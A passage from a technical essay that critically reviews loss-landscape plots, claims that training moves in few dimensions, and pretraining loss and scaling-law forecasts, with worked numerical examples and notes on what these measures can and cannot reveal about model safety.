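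More general changes of coordinates cause the same problem. Dinh and colleagues show that reparameterising the weights can make a chosen minimum flatter or sharper than the others without changing any prediction. Filter normalisation is one convention among many, and the main argument for it is the correlation Li and colleagues found. It also doesn't prevent a saddle from looking like a minimum, as ResNet-56 still did when Böttcher and Wheeler normalised their random directions this way.

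Current papers do not all scale their directions the same way. *Mind the Gap* (2025), on networks built from logic gates, cites the procedure of Li and colleagues but scales each direction as a whole to length 1, so large and small filters receive changes of similar size. The appendix on human-object interaction scales each block of weights separately. *Sharpness of Minima in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2025) describes plain random vectors, although it notes that rescaling the network's layers leaves the function unchanged. Each choice may be reasonable within its paper, but readers cannot compare the widths of the bowls across papers.

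Even a sound measure of flatness may not show whether a model will generalise. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports that on synthetic tasks, both sharp and flat models can generalise perfectly. It suggests looking at the shape of the boundary the function has to draw between classes. A complicated boundary may need a sharp solution, in which case sharpness would reflect the task rather than a fault in training.

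### Slices chosen to show a shape

A researcher who searches for a slice, instead of choosing one at random, can find almost any picture. In *Loss Landscape Sightseeing with Multi-Point Optimization*, Skorokhodov and Burtsev (2019) assigned each pixel of a black-and-white image, about 50 × 50 pixels in size, to a point on a plane in parameter space. They then used gradient descent to adjust the plane, lowering the loss at the black pixels and raising it at the white ones.

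Every pattern of a suitable size that the researchers tried appeared clearly in the landscape of a small image classifier. On FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, the pattern looked almost the same whether they measured the loss on training or test images. So an unusual shape that reappears on test data isn't necessarily meaningful.

The result is less mysterious given that the search could adjust about 450,000 numbers to fit 2,500 pixels. The layer sizes they give imply roughly 150,000 parameters for the clothing classifier, and a plane is defined by a corner and two directions, each with that many numbers. Even so, when they used random dots, networks with batch normalisation reproduced the pattern much less well than networks without it, which they took as evidence that batch normalisation makes the landscape smoother.

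Czarnecki, Osindero and colleagues (2019) proved that such patterns exist in general, in *A Deep Neural Network's Loss Surface Contains Every Low-dimensional Pattern*. Their construction is simple:

1. Set all the weights that connect the input to the first layer to zero, so the network ignores its input.
2. Use two biases in the first layer (constants added to the neurons' inputs) as the horizontal coordinates of the picture.
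3. Train the remaining layers to turn those two numbers into whatever output gives the desired loss.

Suppose half the correct answers are 0 and half are 1. A network that always outputs p has an average squared loss of (p − 0.5)² + 0.25. For a point on the surface to have height 0.29, the later layers need to output 0.7 there, and for height 0.41 they need to output 0.9. A large enough network can approximate any smooth function of two numbers, so it can produce any smooth surface.

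The proof requires a smooth, bounded pattern, a first layer with at least as many neurons as the pattern has dimensions, and later layers large enough to approximate the necessary function. The loss must also be able to take every value in the pattern, though a constant may shift the whole pattern up or down. The network size needed depends on the pattern and the desired accuracy, and the theorem doesn't specify it. The pattern carries over to any dataset with the same mix of correct answers, because the inputs have no effect.

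A second theorem covers networks that still use their input, as any practical network would. Its construction zeroes only the connections to the neurons that hold the coordinates, so the other neurons still receive the input. The picture can then include a point whose loss is arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. This theorem also assumes that the first layer keeps different inputs distinguishable and that each example's loss can be smoothly inverted, so that a desired loss determines an output.

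Neither result implies that arbitrary shapes surround an ordinary trained network. Skorokhodov and Burtsev let the search move the whole plane, and Czarnecki and colleagues constructed the network to produce the picture. A random slice through a model trained for another purpose avoids this objection, although it can still fail to reveal a saddle.

The results mean that a hand-picked slice is evidence only that such a slice exists. Milder selection causes a milder version of the problem. *Visualizing, Rethinking, and Mining the Loss Landscape of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) deliberately searches mainstream networks for different types of curve and surface and catalogues them, which is legitimate because the search is the paper's subject. But if a feature appears in 5% of random slices, a researcher who draws 50 has a 92% chance of seeing it at least once, and a reader who sees only that slice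 can't tell how unusual it was. Choosing the axis range afterwards has a similar effect, since a narrow enough range makes most smooth surfaces look flat.

Czarnecki and colleagues also warn that if a developer rewards a network during training for having a pleasant landscape along certain directions, the network might satisfy the requirement without any change in how it treats its inputs. A safety standard that required developers to show a wide, smooth basin in a slice they chose would have the same problem.

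### Plots of the training path

Some pictures also show the path that the weights took during training. Random axes capture almost none of this movement, because in a million dimensions the cosine of the angle between a random direction and any given one is typically about 0.0008. Li and colleagues show that a path looks like a straight line, whatever its real shape, when one axis runs from its start to its end and the other is random.

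They used principal component analysis (PCA) instead, which finds the directions along which the recorded weights varied most. For their nine-layer classifier, the first two components accounted for between 40% and 90% of the variation. They concluded that the paths lie in an extremely low-dimensional space, and suggested that wide, nearly convex valleys explain this.

Judging these percentages requires knowing what PCA gives for a path with no structure. In *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) worked this out for a null model, a random walk in which each step is independent of the ones before. If the space has far more dimensions than the walk has steps, each step is nearly at right angles to all the others. A walk of 1,000 steps therefore moves in about 1,000 different directions, none more important than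 the rest.

PCA nevertheless finds a few dominant components. The squared distance between two points on the walk is proportional to the number of steps between them, so points close in time are close in space and points far apart in time are far apart. A slow wave from one end of the walk to the other captures most of this pattern. For a long walk, component k holds a share of the variance equal to

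6/(π²k²)

In a random walk, the first principal component accounts for 61% of the variance, the second for 15% and the third for 7%. The first two together account for 76%, which is well inside the range that Li and colleagues reported for real training. A training run with 40% of its variance in two components is less concentrated than a random walk.

PCA plots of a random walk also look orderly. Over a walk of n steps, the position along component k at step t follows cos(πkt/n). Since cos 2s = 2cos²s − 1, plotting the second component against the first gives a parabola, and other pairs give looping Lissajous curves. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions and found an excellent match to these predictions. A smooth arc in a PCA plot is therefore not evidence that training followed a smooth course.

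They then compared the null model with ResNet-50, a real network with about 25 million parameters, over 150,000 steps of training on a large image collection. In the middle of training, the plots strongly resembled those of a random walk. The main difference was that the first component explained more of the variance than expected, especially near the end, as it would if the weights also drifted steadily in one direction. A simpler linear model behaved more like a random walk inside a bowl, where the pull toward the centre eventually spreads the variance more evenly over the components.

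Researchers should subtract what the null model predicts before drawing conclusions. Training still differs from a random walk, which would have no tendency to reduce the loss. The extra variance in ResNet-50's first component is evidence of steady drift, but the remaining components give little evidence of further structure. A large share of variance in a PCA plot is therefore not enough to show that training moves in only a few dimensions.

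PCA can also hide movements that matter for behaviour. In a valley with steep and gentle directions, random movement carries the weights farthest along the gentle ones, so these dominate the plot even though moving along them changes the loss least. A small movement in a steep direction could matter much more but hardly appear.

### Comparing models under fixed rules

The best defence of these pictures is that they can suggest hypotheses that other methods can test. For example, the jagged slices of networks without skip connections led to a hypothesis about why such networks are hard to train, and both the eigenvalues and the failed training runs supported it. Comparisons are also more informative than single pictures. If a researcher fixes the centre, scaling, range and data in advance and draws many slices of each model, a consistent difference between two models needs an explanation even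 if neither picture is accurate. However, this can take a large number of slices. In their 2024 chapter, Böttcher and Wheeler needed between 1,000 and 10,000 random slices of their artificial saddles to get stable averages of the curvature.

A picture drawn by fixed rules may still not predict anything. Vlaar and Frankle tested whether the loss along the straight line between a network's initial and final weights indicates how well training went. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, changing one thing at a time and usually averaging over ten runs, and looked for barriers, stretches of the line where the loss rises.

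| Change to training | Loss along the line | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-train on another image collection | no barrier | better |
| Remove batch normalisation | no barrier | worse |
| Use less data | no barrier, or lower ones in parts of the network | worse |
| Make the network deeper | higher barriers in parts of the network | better |

The absence of a barrier was associated with better accuracy in some cases and worse accuracy in others, so the shape of the loss along the line was not a reliable guide to accuracy. *Analyzing Monotonic Linear Interpolation in Neural Network Loss Landscapes* (2021) gives a possible reason. The loss also falls steadily along lines from starting points unrelated to the training run, so this pattern seems to be a broad property of the landscape. Several ordinary training choices also make it disappear.

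A more recent comparison had a clearer result. Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard (2026), in *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks*, compared two common losses for networks that learn to satisfy an equation of physics instead of fitting data. One loss squares the amount by which the network's answer violates the equation, and the other measures an energy that the correct answer minimises. They applied the same methods, including random slices, straight lines, Hessian eigenvalues and searches for paths between solutions, to both losses on two problems.

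Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard had not expected the two landscapes to be so similar, or to look so smooth and convex near the solution. Smoothness in random slices would be weak evidence on its own, but they also examined the eigenvalues. Their finding conflicts with earlier studies they cite, which used the Hessian to argue that such landscapes are often badly conditioned, with both very steep and very gentle directions. One possible explanation is that Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard built the boundary conditions into the network, which removes a penalty term found in many other versions of the loss. Someone could test this by restoring the term and repeating the measurements.

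This kind of test is harder to arrange for questions about AI safety. Researchers can plot a safety score instead of the loss, as they do when mapping safety basins, but they still have to choose the directions of the slice. Random directions show how a model responds to random damage, whereas fine-tuning moves the weights in directions that depend on its data. Comparing two models' slices would be useful for safety if the model with the wider safe region also kept its safe behaviour through more fine-tuning, on datasets not used to draw the pictures.

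## Claims that training moves in only a few dimensions

If training changed a network along only a few directions, a developer could track ten numbers instead of a billion. Researchers have claimed this about the network's weights and, separately, about its predictions. A simple experiment overturned the best-known claim about weights. The claim about predictions has held up better, but it covers only the inputs on which researchers measured it.

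### The gradient in a tiny subspace

An image classifier with k classes usually has about k Hessian eigenvalues much larger than the rest. Their eigenvectors span the dominant subspace, and the remaining eigenvectors span the bulk subspace. *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer, 2018) measured how much of the gradient lies in the dominant subspace as training proceeds.

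They used SGD to train a fully connected network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and two other networks, a small convolutional one and a ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10. Both datasets have ten classes, so the dominant subspace had ten dimensions. The fully connected network had about 90,000 parameters. At each point they computed the gradient g on the whole training set and calculated the fraction

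f = ‖g_dom‖² / ‖g‖²

where g_dom is the part of g inside the dominant subspace. For a random direction in the fully connected network, f would be about 0.0001. In all three networks it started small and soon rose close to 1. A cheaper substitute measure gave similar results for other learning rates, for the Adam optimiser and even for images with random labels. The subspace also changed little after roughly the first 100 steps, whereas the ten next-steepest directions kept changing.

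A small step of gradient descent lowers the loss by about η‖g‖², so if nearly all of g lies in ten directions, a step along only those ten should lower the loss almost as much. From this, Gur-Ari and colleagues concluded that learning "may happen in a tiny, slowly-evolving subspace", provided that the linear approximation is valid.

### Taking the subspace away

Song, Ahn and Yun (2024) tested the inference in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* by changing the updates. They trained a fully connected network on 5,000 MNIST images, a convolutional network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and a transformer on 1,000 sentences from SST-2, a collection of film reviews labelled positive or negative. Once the dominant part made up more than 95% of the gradient's length, they continued training in one of two ways, recalculating the subspace at every step.

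- When they kept only the dominant part of each update, the loss stopped falling and, over a long run, slowly rose.
- When they removed the dominant part and kept the rest, the loss fell as well as it did under ordinary SGD.

At the 95% threshold, the bulk part is only about 31% as long as the whole gradient. When the switch happened, training accuracy was about 53% for the convolutional network and 69% for the transformer, so the dominant-only runs had plenty of room to improve.

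The gradient points into the dominant subspace mainly because of noise from small batches. When Song and colleagues switched from small batches to the whole dataset, the share of the gradient in the dominant subspace quickly fell to nearly zero, and it returned when they switched back. Yet the network followed almost the same path under both methods. With larger learning rates, the alignment appears even without batch noise, because the weights oscillate along the sharpest directions at the edge of stability. Updates restricted to the dominant subspace failed in that setting too.

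They also failed with momentum and Adam, although these methods put less of each update into the dominant subspace. Song and colleagues measured how far each optimiser moved the transformer per unit of gradient. Plain gradient descent moved it by 0.01 in both subspaces, while Adam with momentum averaged 0.0004 in the dominant subspace and 2.7 in the bulk. Across their settings, optimisers that moved further in the bulk trained faster.

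### A valley with two weights

Song and colleagues explain the result with a loss that has just two weights:

L(x, y) = ½(1000x² + y²)

This is a valley with steep walls in the x direction and a floor that slopes gently down along y. At the point (0.01, 0.5), the slope is 10 along x and 0.5 along y, so x accounts for 99.9% of the gradient's length. But x contributes only 0.05 to the loss, while y contributes 0.125. The gradient is large along x because the wall is steep, even though moving along x can lower the loss only slightly.

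The two weights also change at very different speeds. With a learning rate of 0.0001, each full-batch step shrinks x by 10% and y by 0.01%. With full-batch steps alone, x would soon settle at zero and the gradient would then point along y, but batch noise prevents this. Suppose each step uses one of two batches, chosen at random, with losses L + 100xy and L − 100xy. From x = 0.01, one batch moves x to 0.004 and the other to 0.014. The average contribution of x to the loss rises from 0.05 to 0.053, whereas a full-batch step would have cut it to about 0.04.

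The linear approximation fails here because it leaves out the curvature. It predicts that the step along x will lower the loss by 0.01, but the curvature adds an average of 0.013 to the loss. Over many steps, x settles into fluctuations of typical size 0.023y. The slope along x is then typically about 23 times the slope along y, however far down the valley the weights have moved.

Starting from (0.01, 0.5), 20,000 steps give these averages:

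| Weights that the updates may change | Final y | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| both (ordinary SGD) | 0.07 | 0.0035 |
| x only (dominant) | 0.5 | 0.19 |
| y only (bulk) | 0.07 | 0.052 |

Updates to x alone leave the loss slightly above its starting value of 0.175. Updates to y alone make nearly all the possible progress along the valley floor, but they leave x at 0.01, which adds 0.05 to the loss. The real networks did not show this added loss, so the valley is only a rough model of them.

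In *Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (2026), Deng, Liao and colleagues, including Song, extended the explanation to quadratic losses with many dimensions. They prove that if the dominant curvatures are sufficiently larger than the others, there is a range of learning rates in which dominant-only updates raise the expected loss and bulk-only updates lower it. At (0.01, 0.5) in the two-weight valley, this range runs from about 0.00008 to 0.4. The theory assumes that the curvature never changes, but in a real network it does.

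Physicists would call x a fast variable and y a slow one. Gur-Ari and colleagues correctly measured the gradient's direction, but the gradient mostly reflects the fast variable, while long-run progress depends on the slow one. Someone who tracked only the ten dominant directions would therefore miss most of the learning, even though those directions account for most of each update.

### Later experiments and their limits

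Several groups have since repeated the result in other settings. In *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD*, Dimlioglu, Topollai and Choromanska (2026) split training among four workers, which each took five steps on their own data before averaging their weights. They used a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a two-layer transformer. Training stalled when they confined the averaged updates to the dominant subspace, but closely tracked ordinary training when they removed the part of each update that lay in that subspace.

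*DOME* (Nicolas, Maouche and colleagues, 2025) estimated the noisy directions from how much the gradients of single examples differ within a batch, without using the Hessian. Removing those directions discarded most of the gradient's length without harming the training of image classifiers.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BSFA*, rescaled the dominant and bulk parts instead of removing one. On a transformer with two million parameters, multiplying the dominant part by anything from 0.1 to 3 hardly changed the speed of training, although larger multiples caused more spikes in the loss. Tripling the bulk part made training much faster, and tripling both made it diverge. They then applied the idea to language models with 72 million and 134 million parameters, estimating the dominant subspace from recent updates, and pretraining was about twice as fast as with AdamW. This speedup is good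 evidence that the bulk matters in language models too, although these models are tiny by current standards.

Movement in the dominant subspace is still useful, as it seems to hold the sharpness down. In *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions*, Zakarin and Singh (2025) switched a small digit classifier to either dominant-only or bulk-only updates at many points in training. Dominant-only updates helped briefly at the very start. If the switch came at step 30, the loss kept falling until about step 50 and then stalled. Bulk-only updates usually reached a lower training loss than SGD, but at larger learning rates they often made training diverge. The sharpness kept rising in these runs, whereas it levelled off under SGD.

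Zakarin and Singh also mixed the two parts in different proportions. Giving the bulk more weight lowered the training loss, but test accuracy was highest when the dominant part had relatively more weight. This matters when judging a model by the directions in which its loss falls, because the directions that helped most on the training data were not the ones that helped most on new images.

Even finding a dominant subspace can be difficult in a language model. *Accelerating LLM Pre-Training through Flat-Direction Dynamics Enhancement* (2026) supports part of the original picture, reporting that gradients approximate the directions of largest curvature within individual weight matrices of a 120-million-parameter model. But *No Subspace to Track* (2026) split one batch into halves on Pythia-160M, an open language model, and compared the leading directions of the two gradients. The halves were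 0.64 to 0.71 apart, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means that every direction is at right angles to its counterpart. The apparent change over a stretch of training was 0.74, so most of it was sampling noise. The comparison used the leading directions of the gradient, not of the Hessian, but anyone who tracks a subspace during training needs the same check.

### Two different subspaces called the bulk

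Belrose and Scherlis (2024), in *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. Their network could not learn when they confined training to a subspace they also call the bulk.

They studied how a network's final weights depend on its initial ones. The training Jacobian is a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which final weight i changes when initial weight j changes. Its singular values give the factors by which training stretches or shrinks small differences between starting points. Belrose and Scherlis computed the matrix for a network with 4,810 parameters that reads small images of digits, and found three groups of directions:

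- Along about 500 directions, training magnified the initial differences.
- Along about 3,000, the factor was extremely close to 1, so initial differences passed through training almost unchanged. This is their bulk.
- Along about 750, training shrank the differences. They call these directions stable.

Training worked when confined to about 300 of the most stable directions. When it was confined to the directions with factors nearest 1, it failed unless it could use around 4,000 of them, many of which lie outside the bulk.

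To see why this need not conflict with the result of Song and colleagues, add a third weight z to the valley and let the loss ignore it. The full-batch version of the example then gives:

| Weight | Share of an initial difference left after 20,000 steps | Song and colleagues | Belrose and Scherlis |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | practically 0 | dominant | stable |
| y | 0.14 | bulk | stable |
| z | 1 | bulk | bulk |

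Song and colleagues define the bulk as everything outside the steepest directions, which includes both y and z. Belrose and Scherlis include only the directions that training leaves unchanged, which here means z. Updates to y and z together can lower the loss, but updates to z alone cannot. The same could be true in the digit network. With ten classes, the first definition gives a bulk of 4,800 dimensions and the second gives one of 3,000, so at least 1,800 dimensions of the first bulk lie outside the second. Confirming that learning happens in those remaining dimensions would require measuring both subspaces in one network.

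*Hessian Surgery* (2026) reports an experiment that fits this account. A 20-step walk through a classifier's bulk (in the first sense of the word) left the loss nearly constant. Most bulk directions can have almost no effect on the loss even if the bulk also contains the few directions along which the network learns.

The directions that training ignores can still affect behaviour. Belrose and Scherlis moved the trained weights along each direction and measured how much the predictions changed. Moves along the ignored directions, which they call the bulk, had almost no effect on ordinary test images. On random noise images, these moves had about as much effect as moves along other directions, and on digits with inverted colours their effect was no longer much weaker than that of other moves.

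For example, suppose one pixel is black, with a value of zero, in every training image. The weights attached to it never affect the output during training, so their gradient is zero and they keep their random initial values. If the pixel lights up after release, those random values affect the output. Belrose and Scherlis tested only a very small network and inputs far from its training data, so their experiment does not show how often this happens in language models.

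### Directions of lasting movement

Another low-dimensional account of the weights could still be right, even though the dominant subspace failed. In *Mode Dynamics*, Honarvar (2026) looked for directions, called modes, in the changes between saved checkpoints of a finished run. Much of the back-and-forth motion cancels between checkpoints, so modes reflect lasting movement better than a single gradient does.

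Honarvar tested whether learning depends on these few directions. He first trained a one-layer transformer to find an earlier occurrence of a token and output the token that had followed it. Training was then restarted from the same initial weights, with all movement blocked along the mode that had contributed most to the change in outputs. After 7,000 steps, accuracy on new sequences was 29.8%, compared with 95.7% in ordinary training. Blocking other modes that had moved a similar amount but affected the outputs less left accuracy at 86% to 89%. So learning can depend heavily on a few directions, but Honarvar could identify them only after the first run had finished.

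The same method can closely fit the changes in a model's outputs and still get its predictions wrong. On Pythia-70M, a small language model, 20 of 50 modes reproduced the changes in the model's raw output scores with an R² of 0.97, where 1 is a perfect fit. Yet the reconstruction's top-scoring next token differed from the real model's on all 128 test passages. R² averages over all 50,304 possible tokens, whereas the model's choice depends only on which one scores highest. Part of the gap came from coarse numerical integration. With finer steps and 80 of 100 modes, the reconstruction chose the same token as the real model 64% of the time, compared with 97% when Honarvar kept every mode.

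### A shared path through prediction space

Other researchers track networks' predictions instead of their weights. *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (Mao, Griniasty and colleagues, 2023) represents each network as a point, given by the probabilities it assigns to every class for every image. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and the ten probabilities for each image add up to 1, so the points lie in a space of 450,000 dimensions. Researchers can compare networks of any size or design in this space.

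They trained 2,296 configurations on CIFAR-10, varying the architecture, size, optimiser, learning rate, batch size, regularisation, data augmentation and random start. Saving each run at about 70 moments gave 151,407 models. They measured the distance between two models by

d = −(1/N) Σₙ log Σ_c √(pₙ(c) qₙ(c))

where N is the number of images, and p and q are the probabilities that the two models give to class c for image n. The distance is zero if the models agree completely. For one image with two classes, a model that gives the first class 90% and a model that gives it 50% are about 0.11 apart.

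A method related to principal component analysis then placed all the models in a low-dimensional space while preserving these distances as well as possible. Three dimensions accounted for 76% of the "stress", a measure of how well the distances are preserved, analogous to explained variance, and 50 dimensions accounted for 98%. In a smaller experiment on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, three dimensions accounted for 84%.

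Even a random walk looks low-dimensional by this kind of measure, so high percentages for a single path would mean little. But thousands of independent random walks would head in different directions, whereas these networks followed similar paths. Successful runs all start near uniform guessing and end near the correct training labels, so some similarity is unavoidable and the middle of the path is more informative. The networks did not take the shortest route between those points, and networks that had first learned random labels soon joined the same route as the others. Architecture made the biggest difference to the path, followed by optimiser and batch size. Larger networks moved along much the same path as smaller ones of similar design, but faster.

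This is the most promising low-dimensional result for forecasting, because it holds across networks. A developer who had mapped the path with small models might predict the order in which a larger model will learn to classify the same images. Mao and colleagues did not make such forecasts, and the path has no equation of motion for predicting when a new network will reach each point.

### Why the path has few dimensions

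Large networks can fit even random labels, so the shared path cannot come from a limit on what they can represent. Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2025), in *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks*, attribute it to the task. They noticed that linear models, which only take weighted sums of their inputs, cover a similar region of prediction space, and these models are simple enough to analyse exactly.

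In a linear model with squared loss, the errors split into independent patterns. Gradient descent with learning rate α multiplies the error in pattern i by 1 − αλᵢ at every step, so after T steps the share remaining is

(1 − αλᵢ)ᵀ

Here λᵢ measures how strongly pattern i appears in the training inputs. In real images, text and sound, these strengths fall off very quickly, much as the eigenvalues of sloppy models do. The analysis assumes that each is smaller than the one before by a constant factor. With a factor of e (about 2.7), a largest strength of 1 and α = 0.5, the errors shrink as follows:

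| Pattern | Error left after 100 steps | Error left after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 0.1% | practically 0 |
| 5 | 40% | practically 0 |
| 10 | 99% | 54% |
| 15 | practically 100% | 99.6% |

With a hundred times as much training, the model learns only about five more patterns. The path has few dimensions because training ends before the model learns most of the others. The 2025 analysis also shows that the path has more dimensions if the random initial weights are large compared with the weights that solve the task, because each run then starts with its own errors in many patterns.

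The proof covers linear regression and closely related models, but not deep networks. The evidence linking it to deep networks is empirical. A low-dimensional map built only from linear models also represents the deep networks' predictions well. This reasonably supports the explanation, but it also weakens the case for using the shared path to understand a particular network. If a model that only takes a weighted sum of pixels follows much the same path as a deep network, the path mostly reflects the images.

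### Behaviour on other inputs

The shared path carries over to some new inputs. On CIFAR-10 test images, three dimensions still accounted for 63% of the stress, and networks with the same architecture tended to make the same mistakes. These images come from the same source as the training images, so this is the easiest kind of generalisation.

The architectures separated more on the test images than they had on the training images. The median fully connected network misclassified 1.5% of training images and the median large residual network almost none, but their error rates on test images were 39.7% and 9.6%. Two networks can therefore follow similar paths on the training data while their error rates on new images of the same kind differ by 30 percentage points.

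The explanation in terms of the task gives a reason to expect larger differences on inputs of a different kind. Suppose an unfamiliar input consists mainly of pattern 15 in the linear example. After 10,000 steps, the model's answer still depends almost entirely on the random initial weights, although the training loss may be close to zero. Belrose and Scherlis found something similar in their nonlinear network. The shared path is evidence about patterns common in the data used to draw it, but a rare, dangerous request may depend on other patterns.

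The distance measure can also hide disagreements on inputs it includes. Suppose two language models respond identically to 9,990 of 10,000 prompts. On the other ten, which are dangerous, one model has a 99% chance of refusing and the other has a 99% chance of complying. If each response is treated as a choice between refusing and complying, the distance between the models is only 0.0016. In the 2023 experiment, networks within the same broad family of architectures were typically about 0.1 apart at the same stage of training, some 60 times as far. The safe and dangerous models would therefore be nearly indistinguishable on a map of all 10,000 prompts.

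A developer could draw a separate map for the ten dangerous prompts, where the distance would be 1.6. But the developer would have to choose the prompts in advance, and the map would still not cover dangerous requests unlike any of them.

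## Pretraining loss as a one-number summary of a model

Developers of language models rely heavily on a single number to describe a model, its pretraining loss. This is the model's average error, at the end of pretraining, in predicting text it did not train on. It is the most successful reduced description in practice because developers can forecast it before training the model. But models with the same loss can differ greatly in what they can do and in how further training changes them.

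### Loss, perplexity and compression

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) illustrates the loss calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". If a model gives "chocolate" a probability of 0.5 after the first three words, the loss on that token is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. If the probability is 0.05, the loss is 3.0.

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss, so log-perplexity is another name for the loss. A loss of 0.91 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.5, which means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens.

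Pretraining loss also measures compression. An ideal code uses log₂(1/p) bits for a token the model gave probability p, so better predictions make shorter files. At a loss of 0.91, each token takes about 1.3 bits on average. Pachocki describes pretraining as training a compressor, and argues that most other methods in modern AI use the intelligence this creates. It is plausible that learning to compress creates intelligence, because a model has to capture much of the structure of computer programs to compress them well.

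An average loss can hide a large change on a few tokens, just as the distance between two models on a map of 10,000 prompts can hide a large change on a few prompts. If a model's loss rises by 5 on one token in 10,000 and doesn't change on the rest, its average rises by only 0.0005.

### A worked extrapolation

Scaling laws usually have the form

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

where C is the computing power used in training and L is the loss. E is the floor that the loss approaches as C grows, partly because nobody can predict text perfectly. A and α are constants that researchers fit to finished runs.

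Suppose a developer trains three small models, each with ten times the computing power of the one before, and measures losses of 2.00, 1.80 and 1.64. The loss fell by 0.20 and then by 0.16, so each fall is 0.8 times the previous one. That ratio gives α ≈ 0.097, and continuing the pattern gives a forecast:

| Computing power | Loss | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | measured |
| 10 | 1.80 | measured |
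| 100 | 1.64 | measured |
| 1,000 | 1.51 | forecast |
| 10,000 | 1.41 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.33 | forecast |

Adding up all the remaining falls puts the floor E at 1.00.

The forecast is fairly sensitive to errors in the small runs. If the third loss were 1.65 instead of 1.64, the ratio would be 0.75, the forecast for the largest model would rise from 1.33 to 1.39, and the floor would rise from 1.00 to 1.20. The data determine the floor much less precisely than they determine the next few losses, as with the parameters of sloppy models. Developers reduce this problem by fitting many runs.

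Such forecasts have worked across large differences in computing power. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's internal code from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. Few other reduced descriptions of training have passed a test in which the developer committed to a number before such an expensive training run.

Scaling laws still lack most of what makes physicists trust an effective theory. Developers fit the constants instead of deriving them, and the formula contains no small parameter that would indicate where it stops working.

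### The break in 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 models, from GPT-3.5 onward, on a fixed set of text from its own codebase. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model, with a loss of about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

In work for METR, which evaluates AI models, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to these figures (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026). The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speedup of between four and ten times (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

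Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of slope. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from 0.76, a model would reach 0.70 in under three years on the old trend and in under five months on the new one.

These lines plot loss against date, whereas a scaling law relates loss to computing power, so the break alone does not refute any scaling law. Raschka would like to see the same data plotted against computing power, which would help show whether OpenAI moved quickly along an existing curve by using much more computing power or moved to a new curve by finding better methods. Under a power law, steady acceleration is hard to explain without one or the other. In the worked example, multiplying computing power by ten every year would lower the loss by less each year.

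In the forum post *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) proposes that both happened. gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then combined two years of accumulated research with a backlog of unused computing power. As evidence, gw cites a remark by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that a model from around March 2026 brought two years of research to fruition at once.

Anthropic's figures fit this account fairly well. According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026 than before, but that the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. If gw is right, OpenAI's curve should become less steep once the company has worked through its backlog. Pachocki instead thinks an avalanche of pretraining advances could conceivably arrive as soon as 2027. The next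 few models should help show which view is closer to the truth.

Measurement problems could also have distorted the curve. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes a concern that the figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A line of code with a total loss of 12 has an average loss of 1.0 per token if it is split into 12 tokens, but 1.2 if it is split into 10. A switch to longer tokens can therefore hide real progress. This switch might explain part of the flat stretch before 2026, but it happened too early to explain the break. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the whole shape may be an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible, since OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out text is small.

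### A law for one recipe

The constants E, A and α depend on the training recipe, meaning the particular combination of data, architecture and learning rule. Suppose a new recipe needs only a tenth of the computing power to reach any given loss. In the worked example, the old law fitted every earlier run perfectly and predicts a loss of 1.51 at 1,000 units, but a model trained with the new recipe reaches 1.41.

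According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Outsiders had estimated much more because they underestimated how far better training recipes could replace computing power.

A training recipe can also lower the measured loss without improving the model in general. Raschka lists the share of code in the training data among the mundane choices developers make. OpenAI measures its loss on code, so a model trained on more code would probably score better even if it understood history or medicine no better. Developers can trust a scaling law most when the new model differs from the old ones only in size, and least just after a research breakthrough.

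### Equal loss, different capability

Even a perfect forecast of pretraining loss would leave out the reinforcement learning that follows. In his reply to Pachocki, Kaplan compares losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) and Faisal both give the figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
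|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

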